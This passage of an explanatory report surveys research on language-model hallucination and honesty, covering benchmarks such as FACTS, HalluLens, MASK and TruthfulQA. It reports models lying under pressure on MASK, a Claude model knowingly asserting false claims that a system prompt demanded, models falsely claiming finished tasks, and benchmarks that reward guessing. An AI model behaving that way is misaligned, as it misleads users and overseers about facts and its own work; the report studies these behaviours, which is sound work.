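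Error rates also depend on how precise the answer must be. Someone who guesses at random is right half the time on a true-or-false question but only once in 365 times on a birthday. In Niimi's references, GPT-4.1 recalled titles and first authors most easily. It got journals and page numbers right only for papers with far more citations, and was unreliable on years even for those papers. Subjects that depend on dates, doses or section numbers will therefore tend to have higher error rates than subjects in which a general description is enough.

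### The language of the question

*BHRAM-IL* (Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on questions in English, Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi and Odia, most of them translations of the same originals. On questions with a false premise, such as who the prime minister of Gujarat is (Indian states have chief ministers), the average score was 0.57 in English and about 0.38 in the Indian languages. In mathematics, it was about 0.23 in every language. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated the questions and people checked only about a tenth of them, so poor translations may explain part of the gap between English and the Indian languages.

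Language affects error rates even when the model doesn't have to remember the answer. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) gave five models 1,000 questions per language, each with a Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. A trained classifier then flagged anything in the models' answers that the passage didn't support. The table shows the share of answers with at least one such error.

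| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

English results would have badly underestimated every model's error rate in Icelandic. They predicted the models' ranking better, though not perfectly, as Qwen3-14B was the best model in German but only third in Icelandic. Thoresen and Smart warn that their classifier may raise more false alarms in languages with little training text, so the true differences could be smaller.

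Benchmarks built separately for each language are harder to compare. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) has 827 Arabic questions, many of them selected because models had failed them. This selection raises the error rate, so a high rate on the test can't show that models are worse in Arabic than in English.

### Error rates in medicine and law

Published error rates for medicine vary so much that no single figure represents the subject. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, from 2025, tested seven models on difficult cases with gastrointestinal symptoms. Of 1,876 responses, 685 (37%) contained hallucinations. The share ranged from 21% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 63% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

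*Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) reports hallucinations in 74% of 2,520 assessments of medical images by AI models. Gemini 2.0 had the lowest rate, at 52%, and Perplexity AI the highest, at 83%. Nearly all the errors were findings that the image didn't show. Supplying the patient's clinical context lowered the hallucination rate from 81% to 67%.

The second rate is twice the first, but one task was diagnosing a case and the other was reading images, so the difference is weak evidence about medical knowledge. Current models would presumably do better on both tasks.

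Comparing either figure with an error rate for legal research would have the same problem. AA-Omniscience uses the same task in both subjects, but its published scores don't include a separate error rate for each.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues also argue that the training after pretraining encourages models to guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure of an answer gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Developers who choose among versions of a model by such scores will therefore favour versions that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its scoring guide could still rank "I don't know" below a helpful answer that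 contains hallucinations.

In the 2026 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 21% correctly and 77% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16% correctly and 21% wrongly, because it abstained on the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini was the better model. With both models instructed to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini answered 22% correctly and o4-mini 20%, but GPT-5-mini's wrong answers rose to 77%.

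The proposed remedy is to state in the question how many points a wrong answer loses. If it loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above *t*. That threshold is 75% for a penalty of 3 points and 90% for a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With either penalty, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

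The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* objects that the idea isn't new, and Kalai and colleagues themselves cite earlier work on penalties for errors. A more serious weakness is that they didn't train models under different grading schemes and compare the results. They show that common tests reward guessing, but they only infer that the tests caused models to guess.

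A general tendency to guess rather than abstain raises error rates in every subject, most of all in subjects where the model can answer the fewest questions correctly. Suppose a model can correctly answer 80% of questions in medicine and 40% in law. If it answers wrongly on 90% of the remaining questions and abstains on the others, it gives 18 false answers per 100 questions in medicine and 54 in law. If it answers wrongly on only 10% of the remaining questions, it gives 2 in medicine and 6 in law. Discouraging guesses therefore reduces false answers in both subjects and narrows the gap between them from 36 percentage points to 4.

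### Forecasting errors from fact frequency

If frequency matters this much, a tester might be able to predict a model's error rate in a subject without testing it there. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) came close to trying this in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked the 8,913 resulting references against public databases. Each reference could score up to 1 for matching a real work and being relevant to the topic. One of the researchers co-founded the checking service, but the others compared its verdicts with human ratings and found 94% agreement.

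For 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), they fitted the formula

$$\text{score}=\sigma(1.48\log_{10}P+0.46\log_{10}S-5.19),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

*S* is the number of published works on the topic, and *P* is the number of parameters, apparently in billions, since the coefficients make sense only in that unit. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The formula gives these scores for the most and least common topics:

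| Model size | Climate change | Rural school dropout prevention |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Larger models score higher on both topics, so differences in size make scores in different subjects rise together across models. But the gap between the topics also grows with size, from about 0.2 to nearly 0.5, and starts to narrow only when scores on the common topic approach the maximum. The largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters), scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout prevention.

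Model size explained 42% of the variance in scores, and topic frequency explained a further 18%. Frequency therefore helps in guessing which topics a model will score lower on. In 37 of the 38 models, scores tended to be higher on more common topics, with a median rank correlation of 0.55.

The formula is much less useful for predicting the error rate itself. In the middle of its range, the differences between predicted and actual rates had a standard deviation of 0.18, so a prediction of 0.6 is compatible with an actual rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. Some of that spread is noise from having only ten references per topic, but models of the same size also differed by as much as 0.23. Smith and colleagues measured these differences on the same data they used to fit the formula, so predictions for new topics would probably be worse. They also tested only references, and warn that the formula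 may not hold for other kinds of fact.

Their prompt asked for ten references and no commentary, which left little room to abstain, so the formula estimates how much a model can recall when it has to answer. To predict how many false answers a model would give when free to abstain, a tester would also need to know how often it guesses in that subject.

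## Does reliability on one kind of task carry over to another?

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from questions that models answer from memory. People also ask models to search the web, summarise documents, describe pictures and analyse data. Among leading models, accuracy on one of these tasks is often a poor guide to accuracy on another. A model's tendency to guess may carry over better, though the evidence for this is limited.

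### Four tasks in the FACTS Leaderboard

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested 15 commercial models on four tasks.

The Parametric part tests recall with 2,104 short questions, such as who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*. Every answer is on Wikipedia, and the researchers kept only questions that five models with published weights all got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades each response three times, marking it correct, incorrect, not attempted or unknown.

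The Search part has 1,884 questions that usually take several searches to answer. One requires finding the sum of the birth years of three boxers from the 1960 Olympics. All models use the same search engine, so a better engine can't explain a higher score. Gemini 2.0 Flash grades the answers.

In the Grounding part, a model writes a long answer using only a supplied document, often from a field such as finance, medicine or law. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, check the answer against the document. An answer counts as inaccurate if it contains a single unsupported claim or evades the request, for example by attributing a fall in revenue to "challenges".

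The Multimodal part has about 1,500 questions about images. For each question, people listed the facts a good answer should contain. An automated judge checks that the response covers the essential facts and doesn't contradict the list, the image or common knowledge. One model correctly identified a Mexican locomotive but gave the wrong year for its introduction, so its response was inaccurate.

In all four parts, accuracy is the share of responses that pass, so an abstention lowers a model's accuracy as much as a false statement does. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent, with its rank in brackets.

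| Model | Parametric | Search | Grounding | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 (1) | 83.8 (1) | 69.0 (4) | 46.1 (2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 (2) | 63.9 (13) | 74.2 (1) | 46.9 (1) |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 (5) | 77.7 (2) | 69.6 (3) | 44.1 (3) |
| Grok 4 | 58.6 (3) | 75.3 (3) | 54.7 (10) | 25.7 (14) |
| o3 | 57.1 (4) | 74.8 (4) | 36.2 (14) | 39.9 (8) |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 (10) | 73.2 (6) | 62.1 (5) | 39.2 (9) |
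| GPT-4.1 | 51.5 (6) | 64.6 (12) | 45.6 (12) | 40.1 (7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7 (9) | 60.0 (15) | 69.9 (2) | 41.0 (6) |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2 (7) | 62.4 (14) | 50.0 (11) | 41.8 (4) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 29.0 (11) | 74.5 (5) | 61.8 (6) | 31.1 (12) |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 33.2 (8) | 65.0 (11) | 54.8 (9) | 33.1 (11) |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 (14) | 67.9 (7) | 58.3 (7) | 41.5 (5) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.4 (13) | 66.3 (9) | 56.1 (8) | 28.6 (13) |
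| o4-mini | 20.5 (12) | 66.2 (10) | 29.3 (15) | 34.5 (10) |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8 (15) | 67.3 (8) | 43.1 (13) | 17.7 (15) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did well with documents but ranked 13th in web search. OpenAI's o3 ranked fourth in both recall and search but second to last in grounding. Accuracy levels carry over even less well than ranks. For example, Grok 4 Fast answered 16% of the recall questions correctly and 67% of the search questions.

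### How far the rankings agree

Cheng and colleagues average the four parts into one score and don't report correlations between them, but the accuracies above are enough to calculate them. Applied to the ranks in the table, the formula used earlier for accuracy and guessing gives these rank correlations:

| | Parametric | Search | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.23 | | |
| Grounding | 0.28 | 0.04 | |
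| Multimodal | 0.54 | −0.10 | 0.54 |

With 15 models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.52 to be significant at the 5% level. Only two of the six correlations do, both at 0.54. If all six were independent and truly zero, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least one would reach that level. Cheng and colleagues also give a lower figure for Claude 4.5 Sonnet's search accuracy, 69.8%, but using it barely changes the results.

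The choice of questions adds too little noise here to hide a strong correlation. The 95% margins of error are about 2 to 4 points, while the models' scores span 24 points in search and 61 in recall. That puts the reliability of each part at roughly 0.95 or more, so correcting for this noise would hardly raise the correlations.

The choice of models matters far more. All 15 are strong commercial models from only four developers. Including only strong models narrows the range of ability, which tends to lower correlations. Removing just the two Gemini 2.5 models raises the correlation between grounding and search from 0.04 to 0.54.

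The way the researchers selected questions may have contributed to those two models' low search ranks. They removed every search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and from one group of questions they also removed those that Gemini could answer with a search. This may have made the Search part harder for the Gemini 2.5 models than for their competitors, though it did not keep Gemini 3 Pro from ranking first.

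The grounding judges are another weak point. People had rated 79% of the responses in a test set as grounded, so a judge that approved every response would have agreed with them 79% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed 76% of the time and GPT-5 72%. Cheng and colleagues reasonably chose these judges by a measure that gives equal weight to recognising grounded and ungrounded responses. But if the judges' mistakes favour certain writing styles, the grounding ranks partly reflect style. The four parts also cover different mixes of subjects, so a change of task is partly a change of domain.

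Comparing successive models from one developer avoids some of these problems. Google DeepMind's announcement of the leaderboard, *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro in search and 35% fewer in recall. But its accuracy was 5 points lower in grounding and about the same in the image task, so whatever Google did to improve search and recall didn't improve performance on those tasks.

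The leaders still differed by task in March 2026, when The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed GPT-5.2 first in grounding, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first in search and Gemini 2.5 Pro first on images.

### Guessing with and without a search engine

For recall and search, Cheng and colleagues also report how often each model declined to answer, so hallucination rates can be calculated. In the rates below, any response the grader marked "unknown" counts as wrong.

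| Model | Hallucination rate, recall | Hallucination rate, search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 20% | 30% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 90% |
| o3 | 96% | 71% |

Across all 15 models, those that guessed often when answering from memory also tended to guess often when their searches failed. The rank correlation between the two rates is 0.69, compared with 0.23 for accuracy. One would expect this if training gives a model a general tendency to guess, while recall and search draw on different skills.

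Much of the correlation, though, comes from Anthropic's four Claude models, which have low rates on both tasks. Without them, the correlation falls to 0.34, which is compatible with no relation among the other 11 models. The result may therefore mean only that Anthropic trained its models to hold back on both tasks. That would still be useful to someone comparing Claude with other models, but much less useful to someone choosing between a Gemini model and a GPT model.

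The guessing rates themselves carried over poorly. All 15 models except GPT-5 mini guessed less with search than without it, by 3 to 47 percentage points.

### Contradicting the facts or the document

Recall and grounding can also diverge because they test for different kinds of error. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calls a statement an extrinsic hallucination if it is inconsistent with the model's training data, and an intrinsic one if it is inconsistent with the prompt. It treats factual accuracy separately.

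In their example, a model whose training data ends in 2023 may say that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. That is out of date but matches its training data, so it isn't a hallucination. A model might also be given a document that places the 2024 games in Cape Town and be asked where the document says they were held. If it answers "Paris", it has hallucinated, even though the games really were in Paris.

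A model that repeats every error in a document can be perfectly faithful to it, so a high score for faithfulness to documents doesn't quite measure truthfulness. The difference matters less if the document is reliable, as a hospital's own guidelines should be.

Bang and colleagues argue for separate tests because the two kinds of hallucination have different causes. Extrinsic hallucinations often come from gaps in a model's knowledge, and a model can avoid them by abstaining. Intrinsic hallucinations come from a model failing to understand or follow the text it was given, even when that text contains the answer.

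Error rates also differ widely between tasks. When GPT-4o attempted short questions based on Wikipedia, 45% of its answers were wrong. On a test by Vectara, it hallucinated in 1.5% of its summaries of news articles. Llama 3.1 405B got fewer of the short questions it attempted wrong (27%), but hallucinated in more of its summaries (3.9%). However, it declined to answer more than half of the short questions, while GPT-4o declined only 4%.

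A model with a low error rate on summaries may still be unreliable in other work with documents. Bang and colleagues describe FaithEval, a test that uses documents that lack the answer, contradict each other or conflict with common knowledge. Models often answered confidently when the document contained no answer, or fell back on what they had learned in training. Summarizing news rarely raises these problems, so results on that task reveal little about how a model handles them.

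Different tests of memory agree better with one another. *HalluLens* has three, which 13 models took:

- 5,000 short questions about Wikipedia articles, scored by the share of attempted answers that are wrong;
- 250 requests for longer answers, scored by the share of claims that Wikipedia supports;
- questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented bookstore in Hong Kong, scored by how often the model treats them as real.

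Rank correlations calculated from the published scores, which compare how each test orders the models from best to worst, are 0.62 between the short questions and the longer answers, 0.62 between the short questions and the invented things, and 0.48 between the longer answers and the invented things. These are higher than most of the FACTS correlations, perhaps because all three tasks rely on the same stored knowledge. But the models also range from 7 billion to 405 billion parameters, and a wide range of ability raises correlations.

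There were still large exceptions. GPT-4o wrote the most accurate long answers, with 71% of claims supported, but treated invented things as real 42% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B had only 57% of its claims supported but treated invented things as real 7% of the time. Of the two, GPT-4o would have been the better choice for writing encyclopedia entries and Llama for recognising a fictitious drug.

### Unsupported claims in data analysis

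A model analysing data must be faithful to its source but is free to decide what to write. In *Hunt Instead of Wait*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models a database and tools for querying it, but no question to answer. The models chose what to investigate and wrote up their findings. The three databases held company accounts, data from wearable devices, and hospital records. The task was the same each time, so the study is a rare comparison of domains within a single complex task.

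The researchers sampled 1,850 findings from ten models and looked for true claims that the model could not have inferred from the data it had seen. The table shows the share of findings that contained such a claim.

| Model | Company accounts | Wearables | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.9% | 0% | 2.4% |
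| GLM-4.6 | 3.3% | 1.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 5.6% | 5.7% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 5.0% | 1.1% | 6.2% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 7.7% | 0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 8.0% | 3.9% | 5.3% |

The average was 4.0% for company accounts, 2.6% for hospital records and 1.2% for wearables. Liu and colleagues suggest that models had little memorised knowledge to add to the wearables data, which they had to relate to mental health surveys. With company accounts, models often attributed a change in the figures to a real event, such as an acquisition, that wasn't in the data. With hospital records, some models retrieved only part of a patient's medication list and filled in the rest with drugs commonly used for the condition. Such a guess may be right, but a doctor would assume it came from the patient's record.

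In recall tests, models make fewer errors in subjects they know well. In data analysis, knowing a subject can cause errors, because it gives the model plausible claims to add that the data don't support. A low error rate in recall is therefore no reason to expect few unsupported claims in data analysis.

Comparisons between individual models in the table are unreliable because the sample averages only about 62 findings per model and database. One more unsupported claim would typically raise a rate by 1.6 points. MiniMax-M2's 9.1% on hospital records could come from as few as one unsupported finding out of 11. A model with a rate of zero may still make such claims.

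The rates also leave out false statements, which matter more for truthfulness. Liu and colleagues examined 206 cases in which models failed to establish a fact that the data supported, and found that 58% resulted from too little exploration of the data. In other cases, models drew conclusions that the data didn't justify or mistook a downward trend for an upward one. Claude 4.5 Sonnet established the most facts of any model tested but had the third-highest average rate of unsupported claims among these ten. Overall, the researchers found no significant correlation between that rate and accuracy.

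### Spotting errors that are already there

Developers increasingly use models to check the work of other models, so it matters whether a model that writes accurately also recognises errors. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tested 14 models on this. They had other models insert errors into accurate texts and records of AI agents at work. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps using tools, and an inserted error might be a misreported tool result.

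Models found errors in text more easily than in records of agents' work. With half credit for answering "uncertain", Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85% on the English texts and 72% on the English agent records. On the Chinese agent records, most models scored close to 50%, the score expected from guessing.

Qiu and colleagues then checked whether their inserted errors were a good substitute for errors that models make naturally. They correlated the 14 models' detection scores on the two kinds of error. These scores measure how well models find hallucinations, not how often they produce them.

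| Measure of detection | Chinese text | English text | English agent records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| Precision (share of flagged items that contain an error) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Recall (share of items with an error that the model flags) | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.87 |

For text, a test with inserted errors predicts well which models will find natural ones. For agent records, accuracy on inserted errors predicts almost nothing about accuracy on natural ones (0.17), although precision and recall carry over fairly well. There are two likely reasons for the low figure. Thirteen of the 14 models scored between 66% and 72% on the inserted errors, so their scores barely distinguished them. The two sets also contained different proportions of errors, so a model that flagged everything would score about 50% on the constructed set and 64% on the natural one. The low figure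 is therefore weak evidence that skill at checking agents' work doesn't carry over.

Writing accurately and finding errors seem to be related. Models that wrote more accurate descriptions of people, places and things in Chinese also tended to be better at locating errors in Chinese texts, with a correlation of 0.83 (0.74 by rank). Qiu and colleagues think this is mainly because both tasks depend on remembered facts. The 14 models range from small open ones to the leading commercial ones, so the correlation among models of similar ability could be much lower.

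Training on error detection carried over less reliably. Qiu and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on the errors they had inserted, and both became better at finding errors of the same kind. On test sets from other researchers, the models improved on Chinese text but did worse than before training on English text and agent records.

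## Do accuracy and honesty go together?

Most of the tests described so far gave models no reason to state something they represented as false. In use, a model may have a reason, such as a company's instructions that favour a certain answer or a user's request for a draft that defends a false claim. Among models that know a fair amount, accuracy is a poor predictor of what they do in such cases. It predicts much better whether they repeat common misconceptions, probably because avoiding misconceptions depends largely on knowledge.

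### How MASK separates lies from mistakes

Ren and colleagues built MASK to compare what a model states under pressure with what it states without pressure. The benchmark has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

To find out what the model believes, the researchers ask a neutral question about the claim three times. For yes-or-no claims, they also ask two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief about the claim. In about a quarter of the examples, the prompt supplies the facts, so these questions are unnecessary.

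A separate, human-written prompt then gives the model a reason to assert something false. It may contain the start of a misleading article for the model to continue, ask for invented statistics, or give the model private facts along with instructions to tell the user something different. The researchers left out obvious fiction and silly requests, because a false statement in a story doesn't deceive anyone. They also avoided prompts that claim to offer new evidence, which might change the model's belief instead of testing whether its statements match that belief.

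A judge model extracts the position taken in each response, and a program compares the positions. The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief contradicts the facts. The automated verdicts matched human labels 86.4% of the time on 150 examples. The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether it had lied. Its replies matched their verdicts in 83.6% of the cases where it had taken a clear position.

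### What the first results showed

Ren and colleagues state that no model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, but their full results give 47.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The next best model reached 31%. The table shows six of the 32 models, with all figures in per cent. "Neither" means the model evaded the question or had no consistent belief.

| Model | Accuracy | Honest | Lied | Neither |
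|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82 | 48 | 27 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 22 | 45 | 34 |
| Grok 2 | 73 | 14 | 63 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72 | 22 | 28 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47 | 31 | 34 | 36 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23 | 14 | 13 | 73 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 2 differed by only 10 points in accuracy, but Grok 2 lied more than twice as often. Testing a model once per prompt also understates how readily it lies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied at least once on 42% of the examples when given each pressure prompt ten times.

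Across 27 models, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.87 with training compute, while the honesty score had a correlation of −0.60. The honesty score is the share of examples on which a model doesn't lie, so evasions and missing beliefs raise it, and the negative correlation may not mean that larger models are less honest. Llama 3.2 1B has the highest honesty score of all 32 models, 87%, but is explicitly honest less often than any other.

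In the full results, accuracy across the 32 models has a rank correlation of −0.55 with the honesty score but 0.10 with the share of explicitly honest responses. Among the 21 models with an accuracy above 60%, the correlation between accuracy and the honesty score is 0.21, which is compatible with no relation. The negative trend therefore comes largely from weak models, which often have no consistent belief to contradict.

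Ren and colleagues still found a negative correlation between honesty and computation after they excluded examples on which a model had no belief, though it was weaker. Random answering may partly explain even this weaker correlation. When Llama 3.2 1B took a position, it contradicted its own belief about half the time, as it would if it answered yes-or-no claims at random. GPT-4o contradicted its own belief about two thirds of the time, so random answers can look more honest than informed ones. Ren and colleagues conclude only that honesty does not improve with scale, and are not confident that it gets worse.

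A system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation) asking for honest and truthful answers raised the honesty score by 12.2% for the smaller of two Llama 2 models and 8.8% for the larger. Training the models so that their internal activity resembled what honest prompts produce raised the score by 6.6% for the smaller model and 13.1% for the larger.

### Newer models

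By September 2025, scores were much higher on the *MASK* leaderboard, which Scale AI, a co-developer of the benchmark, runs on the 500 unpublished examples. Claude Sonnet 4 avoided lying in 95% of cases when allowed to reason at length. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models of its time, scored 56%, and Mistral Medium 3 scored 43%. Reasoning seemed to help Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 82% with it and 72% without, but OpenAI's o3-mini, also a reasoning model, scored below 50%.

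*Smarter models lie less*, a forum post, compares the leaderboard's honesty scores with three tests of general capability. The scores correlated at 0.52 with ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles), 0.47 with LiveBench (a combination of several skills), and 0.15 with Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions). The 95% confidence interval for the last correlation ran from −0.21 to 0.50. Each comparison included 24 to 28 models, many of them from the same few developers. According to the post, the leaderboard also omits the share of explicitly honest responses, so some of the improvement could be evasion. Scale AI reports that evasive responses and missing beliefs together made up roughly 25% to 35% of cases.

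*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* previews one person's later replication, which tested seven newer models. Most fitted the original trend, in which honesty fell as computation rose. Two were far more honest than the trend predicted, and they were also at or near the top in accuracy. High accuracy can evidently accompany either high or low honesty, so a developer's training choices are a likelier explanation than scale for the differences in honesty.

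Honesty can also fall from one model to the next within a single company. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives a MASK honesty rate of 95.4% for that model and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest on MASK than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview, although on the public questions of AA-Omniscience it matched Mythos 5, within the margin of error, and outperformed every other Claude model.

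Anthropic traced the decline to system prompts with instructions to make false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its written reasoning, the model identified the claims as false but complied on the grounds that they would do little harm. One could call this following instructions rather than lying, especially if the reader knows what the operator asked for. Ren and colleagues count it as a lie because the text could mislead someone who doesn't know about the instructions. The difference matters to buyers because a hospital that writes its own instructions is at little risk from this behaviour, but a patient using another company's chatbot can't see its instructions.

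Mythos 5.1 looked more honest than earlier Claude models in a different test, in which Anthropic had other models hold thousands of simulated conversations with it and score its conduct. It was less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task or to misrepresent files or messages it had received. A model can therefore become more honest about its own work while becoming more likely to write falsehoods on request. Ren and colleagues break down the MASK results by type of pressure, not by domain, so those results also don't settle whether honesty carries over between subjects.

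### Resisting common misconceptions

Even without any pressure, a model can also state a falsehood because it is popular. Someone who has often read that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis may believe it, and a model trained on the same text may repeat it. TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) has 817 questions designed to elicit such errors.

At first, larger models did worse on TruthfulQA because they had learned more misconceptions. Ren and colleagues note that the trend later reversed with still larger models. They count TruthfulQA among the supposed honesty tests that mostly measure a model's knowledge. A model with the right knowledge can pass even if it would deny the truth to please a customer.

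A Dutch study supports the link with knowledge. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models for possible use by the City of Amsterdam, using Dutch translations of 100 questions each from TruthfulQA and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and general knowledge. The rank correlation between the published scores on the two tests is 0.85. The tests' shared format and machine translator, and the wide range of model sizes, all tend to raise this correlation.

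Samson and colleagues average the three tests into a "factuality" score, on which GPT-5 came first with 0.76. Its lead over Mistral Medium, at 0.75, is too small to mean much with so few questions. On their separate measure of "honesty", GPT-5 scored only 0.14, while GPT-4o, which was almost as factual at 0.73, scored 0.43. Samson and colleagues describe GPT-5 as the least honest model in the study, but GPT-5 Nano, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B and SmolLM3 3B all scored lower in their full results.

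"Honesty" here, unlike in MASK, means acknowledging the problem when a prompt is one the model cannot or should not simply answer. The researchers wrote 530 such prompts in Dutch and counted how often a model did this. Some prompts contained a false premise or left out necessary information. Others needed recent facts, specialist expertise, or the ability to handle something other than text. One asked who the first female prime minister of the Netherlands was, though the country had never had one. Apertus 70B failed because it named Dries van Agt, a man, and corrected itself only later in the answer.

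Nothing in this test establishes what a model believes. One that sincerely accepts a false premise is honest in the sense used by Ren and colleagues, but fails here. The test comes closer to measuring abstention and the ability to notice a faulty question. The types of prompt also produced very different results:

| Type of prompt | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs recent information | 10% | 61% | 66% |
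| False premise | 32% | 70% | 71% |
| Needs specialist expertise | 1% | 4% | 12% |
| Missing information | 28% | 30% | 60% |
| Needs more than text | 1% | 51% | 51% |

GPT-5 was almost as good as GPT-4o at noticing missing information, so its low total comes mainly from the other types. Almost every model failed the prompts about specialist expertise, so those prompts do little to distinguish the models. The researchers turned off extended reasoning or reduced it to the minimum, so GPT-5 might do better in normal use.

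Across all 31 models, factuality and this kind of honesty have a rank correlation of 0.31, with a standard error of about 0.18. More factual models may acknowledge their limits slightly more often, but several of the most factual models are exceptions. Samson and colleagues suggest that recent training rewards confident answers because users find them helpful, but they did not test that explanation.

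### A factor called truthfulness

If truthfulness were part of a general tendency to behave safely, a tester could infer it from other safety tests. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, examined this with eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. Five test whether a model refuses harmful requests, one tests whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful, one covers harm in health contexts, and the last is TruthfulQA.

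Item response theory comes from the study of human examinations. It estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is at the same time, so test-takers who answered different questions can still be compared on one scale. The version used here has two parameters for each question:

$$P(\text{model } m \text{ passes item } j)=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m-b_j)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

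The model's ability is $\theta_m$, and the item's difficulty is $b_j$. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of passing. The discrimination, $a_j$, is how sharply the item separates models just below its difficulty from models just above it. For an item with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, a model with an ability of 0 passes 12% of the time and a model with an ability of 2 passes 88%. With a discrimination of 0.5, the chances are 38% and 62%, so the item separates the two models much less sharply.

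The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then applied factor analysis to the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The best number of factors was two or three, depending on the statistical criterion, but never one.

The researchers called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and truthfulness had a correlation of 0.01, so a model's record of refusing harmful requests is no evidence that it is truthful. Some individual tests were related, though. Models that were stricter on AHB, one of the refusal benchmarks, tended to be less truthful on TruthfulQA, with a correlation of −0.56 between ability on the two.

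The evidence is too thin to justify calling the factor "truthfulness". TruthfulQA is the only one of the eight benchmarks that tests truthfulness. The other benchmark tied to the factor, Do-Not-Answer, tests refusal of harmful requests. The abilities measured by the two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.52, but the researchers don't establish what they have in common. It could be general capability, given how closely TruthfulQA scores followed knowledge in the Dutch study. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their factor names summarise statistical patterns and are not validated traits.

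The factor also cannot show that a model is equally truthful in every subject. The researchers gave each model a single ability score for all of TruthfulQA, which covers many subjects. A model that resisted medical misconceptions but repeated legal ones would receive an intermediate score. Testing for such differences would require separate scores for medicine and law, and enough questions in each to estimate them.

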